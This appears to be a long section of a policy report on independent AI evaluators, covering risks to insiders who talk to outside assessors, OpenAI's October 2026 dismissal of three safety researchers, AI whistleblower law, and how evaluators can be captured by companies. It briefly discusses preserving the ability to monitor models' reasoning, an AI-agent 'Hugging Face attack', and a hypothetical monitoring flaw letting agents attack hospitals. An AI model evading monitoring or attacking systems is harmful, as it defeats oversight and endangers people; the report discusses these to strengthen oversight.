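An evaluator can accept a company's terms if it can describe the remaining limits publicly, the question is still worth answering within them, and both sides have set a date to review the terms. By this test, Apollo was right to accept OpenAI's offer and should push for a better rule on staff conversations before its second report. An evaluator whose reports need the company's approval, as SecureBio's do at Anthropic, can still do useful work, but neither side should call that work independent evaluation until the evaluator can publish freely.

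## The risk to insiders who talk to outsiders

A good access contract protects an evaluator's right to publish, but it may not protect the employee who answers the evaluator's questions. In September 2026 OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak. According to one employee, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had studied the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. METR has since hired him and, by mid-November, had agreed to do more work at OpenAI. Three OpenAI employees questioned in the same investigation lost their jobs.

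### What an insider can lose

An employee who talks to outsiders can lose her salary and any unvested shares, which she does not yet fully own, while an outsider who falls out with the company loses a contact and perhaps access to its models. Suppose, with invented figures, that she has $2 million in unvested shares and that a year of conversations with an evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Her expected loss is $40,000, before counting her pay, for conversations that mostly benefit other people. If she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she usually has 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her visa or leave.

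Companies can also sue people for breaking confidentiality agreements or taking trade secrets. An outsider who receives a trade secret may face a lawsuit too, but an evaluator often has its own lawyers, while an employee has to find and pay for a lawyer.

Some employees keep their jobs but lose influence. If colleagues suspect an employee of repeating what they say, they may stop sending her drafts or inviting her to meetings. She then has less to tell outsiders and less chance of changing a decision, and the outsiders may never find out why.

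### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

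In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's written reasoning. In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies discussed new designs that might let models reason for longer while writing less of it down. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to the proposal in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

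By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access, while Amelia Glaese, the vice-president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

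On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI started a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

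The table lists the reasons they say they heard. It draws on the Journal's account, The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

| Person | Relevant work | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Main technical contact for METR | How he had communicated with METR, including through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR was his job; he received no details and nothing in writing |
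| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable; helped investigate the Hugging Face attack | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property |
| Wang | Safety researcher who had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once |

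Korbak doesn't believe the reason he heard for his firing. He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes the company fired him for those warnings. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

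On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. Mowshowitz quotes its three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors, and not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models.
- It should continue to support open dialogue between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

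They also asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so. They agreed that monitoring models requires a commitment from the whole industry, and said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors. They added that they generally keep employment matters private and that arguing in public would not help. The Hans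 India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has since referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the three requests whether or not it meant to carry them out. Its later actions are better evidence. Korbak and Balesni feared that the company would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors. The third request is harder to check. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, but frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly.

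### What nobody has established

OpenAI has not publicly identified any information that the three mishandled. They say they never received a written explanation and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Nobody has publicly shown who told The Information about Astra, or whether the leak came from anyone connected with the three.

Because the messages were deleted, neither OpenAI nor the people it dismissed can use them to show whether they contained secrets. Korbak called the setting that deleted them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

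Wang's case is especially unclear. She said the only reason she had heard was the email access, but OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may object to something else she did, but it has not said what.

It is also unknown whether the researchers' opinions played any part. The timing fits both accounts, since all three had recently voiced alarm in public and OpenAI had a real leak about a closely guarded design to investigate. The denials don't help much, because both a company that had punished dissent and an employee who had leaked would deny it. OpenAI has seen evidence that the public hasn't and may have legal reasons for keeping it private, but outsiders can't give much weight to evidence they can't examine.

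None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by early December. A retaliation lawsuit might let their lawyers demand the records of the internal investigation. California sued the company on 16 November, but that lawsuit concerns the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) relies on laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, not employment law.

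### The disputes of 2024

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Both had worked on its Superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that it was unclear what the company accused them of leaking. Aschenbrenner later said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company used this as a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to its board.

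Mowshowitz finds this credible. He adds that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action got him fired, and that telling him made the company look worse. He suspects that this experience affected how OpenAI handled the 2026 cases. If he is right, a company may give employees fewer reasons for firing them when it expects them to publish those reasons.

A month later, a dispute over departing employees' shares became public. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. He risked losing vested shares worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from the agreements.

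In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators, and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

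In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove a dismissal like hers was retaliation, and that other employees will notice. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued, claiming the company fired him for repeatedly warning about its Grok chatbot (Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*).

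### What the law protects in December 2026

California has the most relevant law in force, SB 53. Congress has a bill pending, and the European Union has a general whistleblower directive.

| Law | Status | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents; other employees only if they report breaches of SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
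| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, still pending on 5 November 2026 | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law in AI work, or a failure to respond to a specific public danger | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General or members of Congress |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force through each member state's own law | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of many EU laws, with the AI Act added from August 2026 | An internal channel or an official authority; the public only in limited cases |

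SB 53 answers one of the complaints in the 2024 letter by letting some employees report a danger that breaks no law. But the danger has to be a catastrophic risk, which Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) defines as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might be too vague.

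It is also unclear which employees SB 53 protects. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the definition of a covered employee ambiguous. Korbak, who helped investigate a serious incident, would probably have qualified, but a training engineer who noticed the same danger might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

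Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company has to send monthly updates to the person who made the report and give its directors a quarterly summary. This makes it harder for one manager to suppress a warning. An employee who wins a retaliation lawsuit can recover legal fees, but only after finding a lawyer and waiting for the case to end.

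The federal bill would cover more people, including former employees and contractors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

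Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken California's rules. Its sponsor's office said it would replace state frontier safety laws with federal ones, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that the version Representative Trahan is now reworking would override only weaker state laws. An employee who plans to rely on SB 53 next year should check that its protections still apply.

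The EU directive protects people who go public if they first reported the problem and got no adequate response, or if they have good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. It could help someone in OpenAI's Dublin office. Someone employed in San Francisco probably can't rely on it, and neither can a Google DeepMind researcher in London, because Britain has left the EU.

### Reporting a danger and sharing research

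These laws mainly protect reports to managers and public authorities. METR and Redwood are neither, so an employee who sends them confidential research is usually protected only if the company has given permission. The 2024 letter asked for a channel to an independent expert organisation, but SB 53 did not list one.

Suppose an OpenAI safety researcher discovers that a flaw in monitoring could let AI agents attack hospitals. SB 53 protects her if she tells the Attorney General, provided she is a covered employee and has reasonable cause for her belief. But if she sends the same evidence to METR without permission, OpenAI may be able to fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, even if METR would understand the evidence better than the Attorney General.

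The Attorney General may also need her help more. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An employee with direct knowledge could tell investigators which records to ask for.

Most contact between insiders and outsiders has nothing to do with wrongdoing. Balesni's proposal, for example, was about how the industry should build models, and no whistleblower law was written to cover that kind of suggestion. For ordinary research, an employee's best protection is to get clear permission in advance.

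### What an outsider owes an insider

An outsider who wants information from an employee should help protect that employee. The outsider's duties are listed below, roughly in the order they come up.

1. Ask what the company allows the person to share before asking about the subject itself. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt. Permission in writing that names the topic and the recipient is easier to prove later.
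2. Use the channel that the company has agreed to. If an employee suggests moving to Signal because it is convenient, the outsider should get the company's agreement first. Someone who wants to report the company itself should not use its systems, and should talk to a lawyer before sending anything.
3. Keep no more than the work requires. The two sides should agree beforehand when to delete messages and notes, because deletion that nobody has agreed to can look like concealment. The outsider should stop deleting once a lawsuit or official inquiry seems likely.
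4. Never press for secrets. This includes asking a friend to confirm a rumour or hinting that a good person would tell. An evaluator that needs restricted information should ask the company for it, and publish the fact if the company refuses.
5. Point the person to independent legal advice. The company's lawyers work for the company, and the evaluator's lawyers work for the evaluator. The advice is most useful before the employee discloses anything or signs an exit agreement.
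6. Ask before naming them, even in an acknowledgement or a private conversation. The outsider should also agree with the person on how to describe the source, since the details can give them away.

These duties can be frustrating when the danger is urgent. Even if an employee describes an imminent threat that the company is ignoring, the outsider should not collect the documents. The outsider can instead help the employee find a lawyer and reach the right authority the same day.

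### Secrecy and written rules

Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. Rivals could copy a model's design, and thieves could steal the model itself. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*). Secrecy can also help with safety. After The Information's report on Astra, Pachocki worried about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. A company that couldn't trust its staff with such information would probably share it with fewer employees, including fewer safety researchers.

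Written rules on outside contact would protect both company secrets and employees. When Anthropic gave METR broad access in October, it told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. This gives employees both a reason to answer questions and a warning about what to leave out. OpenAI says its policies on sensitive information were clear, and they may have been. But a policy can define what is secret without covering how employees whose job is to talk to METR should do it.

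A useful set of rules would list the approved channels and specify whether staff may use disappearing messages on them. Staff would have someone to ask about unclear cases, who would answer within perhaps two working days. The company would promise not to punish anyone who followed that answer, and would have to explain any dismissal in writing to the person dismissed. The rules would also state that they don't limit reports to public authorities. The company would benefit because staff would make fewer accidental disclosures, and if it had to fire someone, it could point to the rule they broke.

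OpenAI's agreement with Apollo uses lists of approved staff. These lists make clear to most employees whether they may talk to an assessor, but also discourage them from approaching one. Evaluators can ask to see a company's rules for staff before they sign a contract, and can object to any that would keep worried employees away.

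## How outsiders are captured, and when to withdraw

An outsider with a good contract can still end up serving the company's interests without noticing. Economists call this problem *regulatory capture* when it happens to government regulators. George Stigler began the modern work on it in 1971 by arguing that an industry often wants regulation because it needs the state's power to keep out competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes his conclusion that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. A company that stands to gain millions from a rule will lobby hard for it, while customers who each lose a few dollars won't bother to object. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farms owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were too long for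 trucks to compete.

Stigler treated capture as a purchase the industry makes with votes and money. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews later models of what happens inside the agency. In one, a legislature can't see what a company is doing, an agency sometimes finds out, and the company gains if the agency keeps quiet. In an invented example, silence is worth 10 to the company, and the legislature rewards the agency with 4 for reporting. The company can then offer the agency 6, and both will prefer silence. The legislature can prevent this by paying more than 10 for a report or by reducing what the company gains from silence.

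### From regulators to evaluators

The same model fits an AI evaluator if the public takes the place of the legislature. But a company has less to gain by capturing an evaluator than a regulator, because an evaluator can't ban a rival's product. The company can still get softer wording in a report, a later publication date, or a trusted name to mention to lawmakers. An evaluator is also easier to punish. OpenAI can decline to renew METR's access, whereas a bank can't legally keep out an examiner it dislikes.

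Ethics laws also limit what officials may accept. In 2017, a local elected official in California could accept no more than $420 in gifts a year from one source (AEA, *You owe me*, 2017). Nonprofits mostly write their own rules. Some government bodies are in between. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Araujo, Fort and Guest write that the first British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, and report a concern that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

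Outsiders have an advantage over regulators because they can leave. They may also find it easier to recognise capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. But the experts they interviewed suggested 14 different goals for AI regulation, and people who disagree about the public interest will disagree about what counts as capture. A nonprofit, by contrast, has usually written down its purpose and can compare its conduct with it.

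Those interviews also suggest that a company might try to win over academics or think tanks because they can influence policymakers. Experts named this kind of academic capture in 10 of 17 interviews, agenda-setting in 15, and direct advocacy in 13. Most did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. The sample was small, partly a convenience sample, and included nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose models, so the counts reflect what these experts worried about in early 2024, not how often the influence worked.

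More recently, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news articles published around large international AI events. They found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is good evidence that companies try these methods, but weaker evidence that they succeed. Neither study measures how a company wins over a particular evaluator. Most of the good evidence on that comes from outside AI, and covers the influence of money, fear of losing access, career prospects, friendship and a shared outlook, and dependence on the company's information.

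### Money

A payment can influence people even when they have nothing more to gain from the person who paid. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) showed this in a laboratory in Munich. In each round, a student chose one of two products on behalf of another student, the client. The products were lotteries, so it was usually easy to see which was better. The student who chose received 20 tokens whichever product she picked. Before she chose, the seller of one product could give her a gift of 2 tokens. The seller did not yet know how good his product was, would never learn what she chose, and faced a different student in the next round.

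| Situation | How often she chose that seller's product |
|---|---|
| Gifts impossible | 34.2% |
| Seller gave the gift | 67.9% |
| Seller could have given it but did not | 21.2% |

Almost half of the students buying for someone else chose the seller's product after a gift even when it was clearly worse, compared with less than 10% when gifts were impossible. Students buying for themselves responded less to gifts, and not at all if the product was much worse. An evaluator who goes easy on a company is like the students buying for someone else, because other people bear the consequences.

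When the gift was three times as large, students favoured the giver 50% of the time instead of 68%. Malmendier and Schmidt explain that people expect a large gift and so feel less grateful for it. The 2012 paper reports on 356 students, and the version published in 2017 covers 740, according to AEA. The students played anonymously for small sums, whereas METR has a reputation to lose. Still, they understood why the seller had given them the gift and returned the favour anyway. An evaluator that refuses fees but accepts free computing credits, dinners and conference invitations should not assume that these are too small to matter.

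People are also bad at spotting this in themselves. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a survey in which 39% of medical residents believed that gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing, and 84% believed that gifts affected other doctors.

Many AI experts own shares in the companies they would be assessing, which is a larger conflict of interest than accepting gifts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct stake in the company and that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they hold. It also recommends that the field move to payment models that avoid direct financial dependence on audited companies, as in the Gujarat experiment.

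Whoever pays instead has to be careful what they reward. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, use a mathematical model to compare two ways of paying private AI regulators. If regulators are paid only when they catch unsafe behaviour, one good enough to deter it will have nothing to catch and will earn nothing. The researchers recommend paying regulators every time unless they miss something they should have found. A charitable fund could copy this by ending an evaluator's grant if a later incident exposed a flaw the evaluator could have found in the records it had.

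### Fear of losing access

Stock market analysts and AI evaluators face a similar choice. Analysts publish profit forecasts, and for a long time their best information came from private conversations with company managers, who prefer optimistic forecasts. In *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias* (2001), Terence Lim argued that an analyst who wanted only to be accurate might still choose to be too optimistic.

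The reasoning depends on how forecast errors add up:

*average squared error = bias² + variance*

Bias is how far forecasts are wrong in one direction on average, and variance measures how much they scatter. Suppose that an honest analyst with no access has a variance of 25, and that each cent of optimism per share pleases the managers enough to gain access that reduces the variance by 4. If *b* is the bias in cents, the average squared error is *b*² + 25 − 4*b*. This is 25 with no bias and falls to its lowest value, 21, when *b* is 2, so the flattering forecast is more accurate overall. These figures are invented to illustrate a trade-off that Lim proposed. As the trade-off predicts, he found that individual analysts were more optimistic about companies whose profits were hard to predict.

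Analysts could also be optimistic because their banks wanted the company's business, or because they chose to cover companies they liked. Later studies address some of these possibilities. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto (2006) compared the accuracy of analysts before and after they published a recommendation on a company's shares. Analysts who made favourable recommendations became more accurate, relative to other analysts, than those who made unfavourable ones, which suggests that managers were rewarding them with information. The advantage disappeared after October 2000, when a US rule stopped companies from giving important information to selected analysts first. Bin Ke and Yong Yu (2006) found that analysts who started out optimistic and then lowered their forecasts to a level the company could beat were more accurate and less likely to lose their jobs.

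An evaluator can make the same argument as Lim's analyst. If METR dropped one harsh paragraph to keep its desks at Anthropic, it might learn more and report everything else more accurately. But a reader of a single METR report couldn't correct for the omission the way an investor who has seen hundreds of an analyst's forecasts can correct for their usual optimism. The effect of the 2000 rule suggests that if the law gave evaluators a right to information, companies would have less to reward them with.

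*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that researchers who probe models currently risk losing access or facing legal threats. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. An evaluator that lost its place on a company's list would therefore have trouble catching up. Nobody has measured whether AI evaluators soften their reports to protect their access. In the most public case, criticism did not lead to lost access. Anthropic gave METR its widest access five months after METR published a harsh review of Anthropic's reasoning, but it did so after a summer of incidents, when it needed a credible critic more than usual.

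### Career prospects

People may go easy on a company that could later hire them. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Examiners were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when those firms were recruiting. These patents were of lower quality.

Ambition can also make regulators tougher. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Their results mostly fitted the idea that lawyers who hope for a job in private practice enforce the law more aggressively, to show their skill. But they found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

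Which pattern AI evaluators follow probably depends on what their future employers want. Assessors who hope to work at OpenAI will look harder if it hires people who find flaws that everyone else missed, but will be gentle if its managers avoid people who have embarrassed the company. An evaluation organization could get some evidence of this by listing which of its former staff the AI companies have hired and what those people had published about the companies.

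A ban on hiring people with industry experience would be a poor solution. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. An evaluator that hired none of them would be independent but might not know where to look for problems.

### Shared outlook and friendship

James Kwak (2013), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described how regulators can adopt an industry's views without receiving anything in return. Regulators may see the industry's staff as people like themselves, look up to them, or belong to the same social circles. Each of these makes a banker's argument sound more reasonable than the same argument from a stranger. Kwak admitted that this is hard to prove, because a regulator might reach the same opinion by looking honestly at the evidence.

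The closest parallel to embedded AI evaluators is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to investigate what had gone wrong. Beim's confidential 2009 report, which later became public, drew on interviews with New York Fed staff. It described examiners who deferred too much to the banks and so looked for problems and followed them up less aggressively. One employee told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners also feared contradicting their bosses, and the search for internal agreement weakened their findings.

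The employees were looking back after a disaster, when everyone wanted an explanation, and Beim had no comparison group of examiners who worked elsewhere. But they were criticising their own institution, so they had little reason to exaggerate. The report also suggests that capture can take hold within weeks, and METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted much longer.

*Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 studies, groups the causes of capture under closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. At least two of these apply to AI evaluation. NPR reported that METR has disclosed working out of Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. An evaluator who eats lunch with the people she assesses will hear useful things but may find it harder to write that their work is inadequate. A team member who lives or socialises with the company's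 staff should not write the conclusions, but she could still help interpret the data.

Officials can pick up an industry's outlook in the same way. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight. The participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped how senators understood AI's effects and which kinds of regulation seemed realistic.

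### Dependence on the company's information

Even a brave evaluator with no friends at the company can reach the conclusion the company wants if the company chooses the evidence. For example, an honest report on the first transcripts that OpenAI picked for the Hugging Face investigators could have been misleading.

Companies can also swamp an outsider with technical material that only the companies understand, which legal scholars call *information capture*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. It found little evidence that public comments alone are a means of information capture. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. When businesses cited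 their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

This is reassuring about public comments, but anyone can read and answer those. Companies have a much bigger advantage with information that outsiders can't see, such as training records. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that evaluators should be able to report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. An evaluator could adopt this rule without waiting for a law. If it asked for 40 records and received 25, it would publish both numbers and decline to say that the safeguard works.

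### Learning or capture

An outsider who comes to agree with insiders may have learned that they were right. Industry staff know things that outsiders don't, and a person who spent months inside Anthropic and never changed her mind would be a poor evaluator. Reiss (2012) argues that name-calling is unhelpful, and that it is an empirical question whether a close relationship between regulators and industry serves the public. Wallach, reviewing Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's book on capture, relays their complaint that most people who claim capture don't try to establish its cause.

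Probability theory offers a way to tell the two apart. Before an investigation, an evaluator's confidence should equal the average of the confidence levels she might end up with, weighted by how likely each is. If she thinks a safeguard has a 40% chance of failing, and there is an even chance that the investigation will lower her estimate to 20%, then the other half of the time it must raise it to 60%. So if the changes are of equal size, honest learning makes people more worried about as often as it reassures them. If every outsider who gets access comes back reassured, either they were too suspicious beforehand or something other than evidence is changing their minds.

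By this standard, METR's record looks more like learning. One of the Hugging Face investigators later called the attack a major warning shot, and reading Anthropic's private risk report made METR more concerned about the speed of AI research. But a few published cases can't rule out that staff privately chose not to pursue other concerns, so an evaluator needs tests it can apply to itself.

Before a team sees any records, it writes down what it expects to find and what would count as a bad result. For example, it might write that it will call a company's monitoring inadequate if the monitors miss more than 5% of serious incidents. If the monitors turn out to miss 8% and the team still wants to call the monitoring adequate, it has to name the fact that changed its mind. It should also ask whether it would have accepted the same explanation from a company it disliked.

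A possible sign of capture is that an evaluator criticises a company less often after getting access to it. Suppose an evaluator criticised 8 of a company's 20 major safety decisions (40%) in the year before it got access, and 4 of 20 (20%) in the year after. The company may have improved, so the evaluator needs a comparison. If similar outsiders without access criticised 45% of the same decisions in the first year and 40% in the second, improvement might explain 5 points of the 20-point fall, leaving 15 unexplained. Inside information could explain some of the remaining difference, and with only 20 decisions a year, a difference of this size could easily be chance, so it is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove capture.

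The team can ask two people who have never dealt with the company to read the evidence in a draft report, with the conclusions removed, and write their own conclusions. If these are regularly harsher than the team's, the team may have become too lenient toward the company. The reviewers may also be missing confidential context, so the fairest comparison uses conclusions that rest on evidence they can see in full.

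These tests work over a couple of years, if someone keeps the records, but none works well for a single report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* points out that research on how biases and conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgement is still lacking.

### Why disclosure can make matters worse

People usually respond to a conflict of interest by disclosing it. METR does so, and AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, requires it. Readers have a right to this information, but disclosure may not make the evaluator any more honest. In Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, students choosing a product for a client favoured whoever had given them a gift, and they did so about as much when the client was told who gave the gift and which product the student chose.

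In another experiment, disclosure did harm. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer got advice from someone who could examine the jar closely.

| What the adviser earned money for | Did the volunteer know? | Adviser's average suggestion |
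|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 |

Advisers exaggerated most when the volunteers knew about the conflict of interest. They may have expected the volunteers to discount their advice and exaggerated more to compensate, or felt that the warning made exaggeration fair. The volunteers did discount the advice, but not enough, and they earned less than volunteers who weren't warned.

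These advisers were strangers giving advice about coins, whereas an AI evaluator who exaggerated could lose her reputation. Disclosure can also work better when people can avoid the conflict. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often chose not to have any. An evaluation organization should therefore announce a rule before anyone offers it anything, such as publishing every gift from a company within a week. Staff who know a free trip will appear on the website may decline it.

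### Tripartism

Most of these remedies distance the evaluator from the company, which makes it harder for them to cooperate. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) tried to solve this with *tripartism*, which adds a third party, such as a public interest group, to the dealings between a regulator and a firm.

Their reasoning starts from a game in which a watchdog and a company both do badly if neither trusts the other. The company can report its flaws or hide them. The watchdog can be flexible, giving the company time to fix things, or strict, immediately publishing whatever it learns. The payoffs in the version below are invented, with the company's listed first.

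| | Watchdog is flexible | Watchdog is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports flaws | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company hides flaws | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the company and the watchdog meet only once, the company does better by hiding flaws whatever the watchdog does, and the watchdog does better by being strict, so both end up with 1. If they expect to deal with each other for years, each can reward the other's good behaviour and punish betrayal, and they can both get 3. This takes lasting relationships, trust, and enough discretion for the watchdog to be lenient when the company deserves it.

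The same conditions make a corrupt deal possible. The company hides its flaws, the watchdog stays flexible, and their joint payoff is 7 instead of 6. If the company gives the watchdog 3.5 in credits, status or job prospects, both are better off than under honest cooperation, and the public is worse off. A watchdog can prevent this by rotating staff or removing their discretion, but this also destroys the trust that made cooperation work.

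Ayres and Braithwaite would give a public interest group three things:

1. all the information that the regulator has;
2. a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
3. the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

The company and the watchdog would now have to buy the group's silence too. Each needs more than 3 to prefer the corrupt deal, which leaves less than 1 of the 7 for the group. A group that cares about safety will want more than that, so the deal fails. The company and the watchdog can still cooperate honestly, because the group would then have nothing to expose.

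The group might also be corrupt. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take seriously enough the subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Their partial answer is to let rival groups compete for the role, so that one that becomes too lenient can lose its place. The opposite danger is a zealous group that publishes every flaw the company volunteers, so the company stops volunteering them. Ayres and Braithwaite's article *Tripartism*, which preceded the book, concludes that some forms of capture are desirable. For instance, if a company persuades a watchdog to drop an expensive demand that protects nobody, the watchdog has given way to industry but the public has lost nothing.

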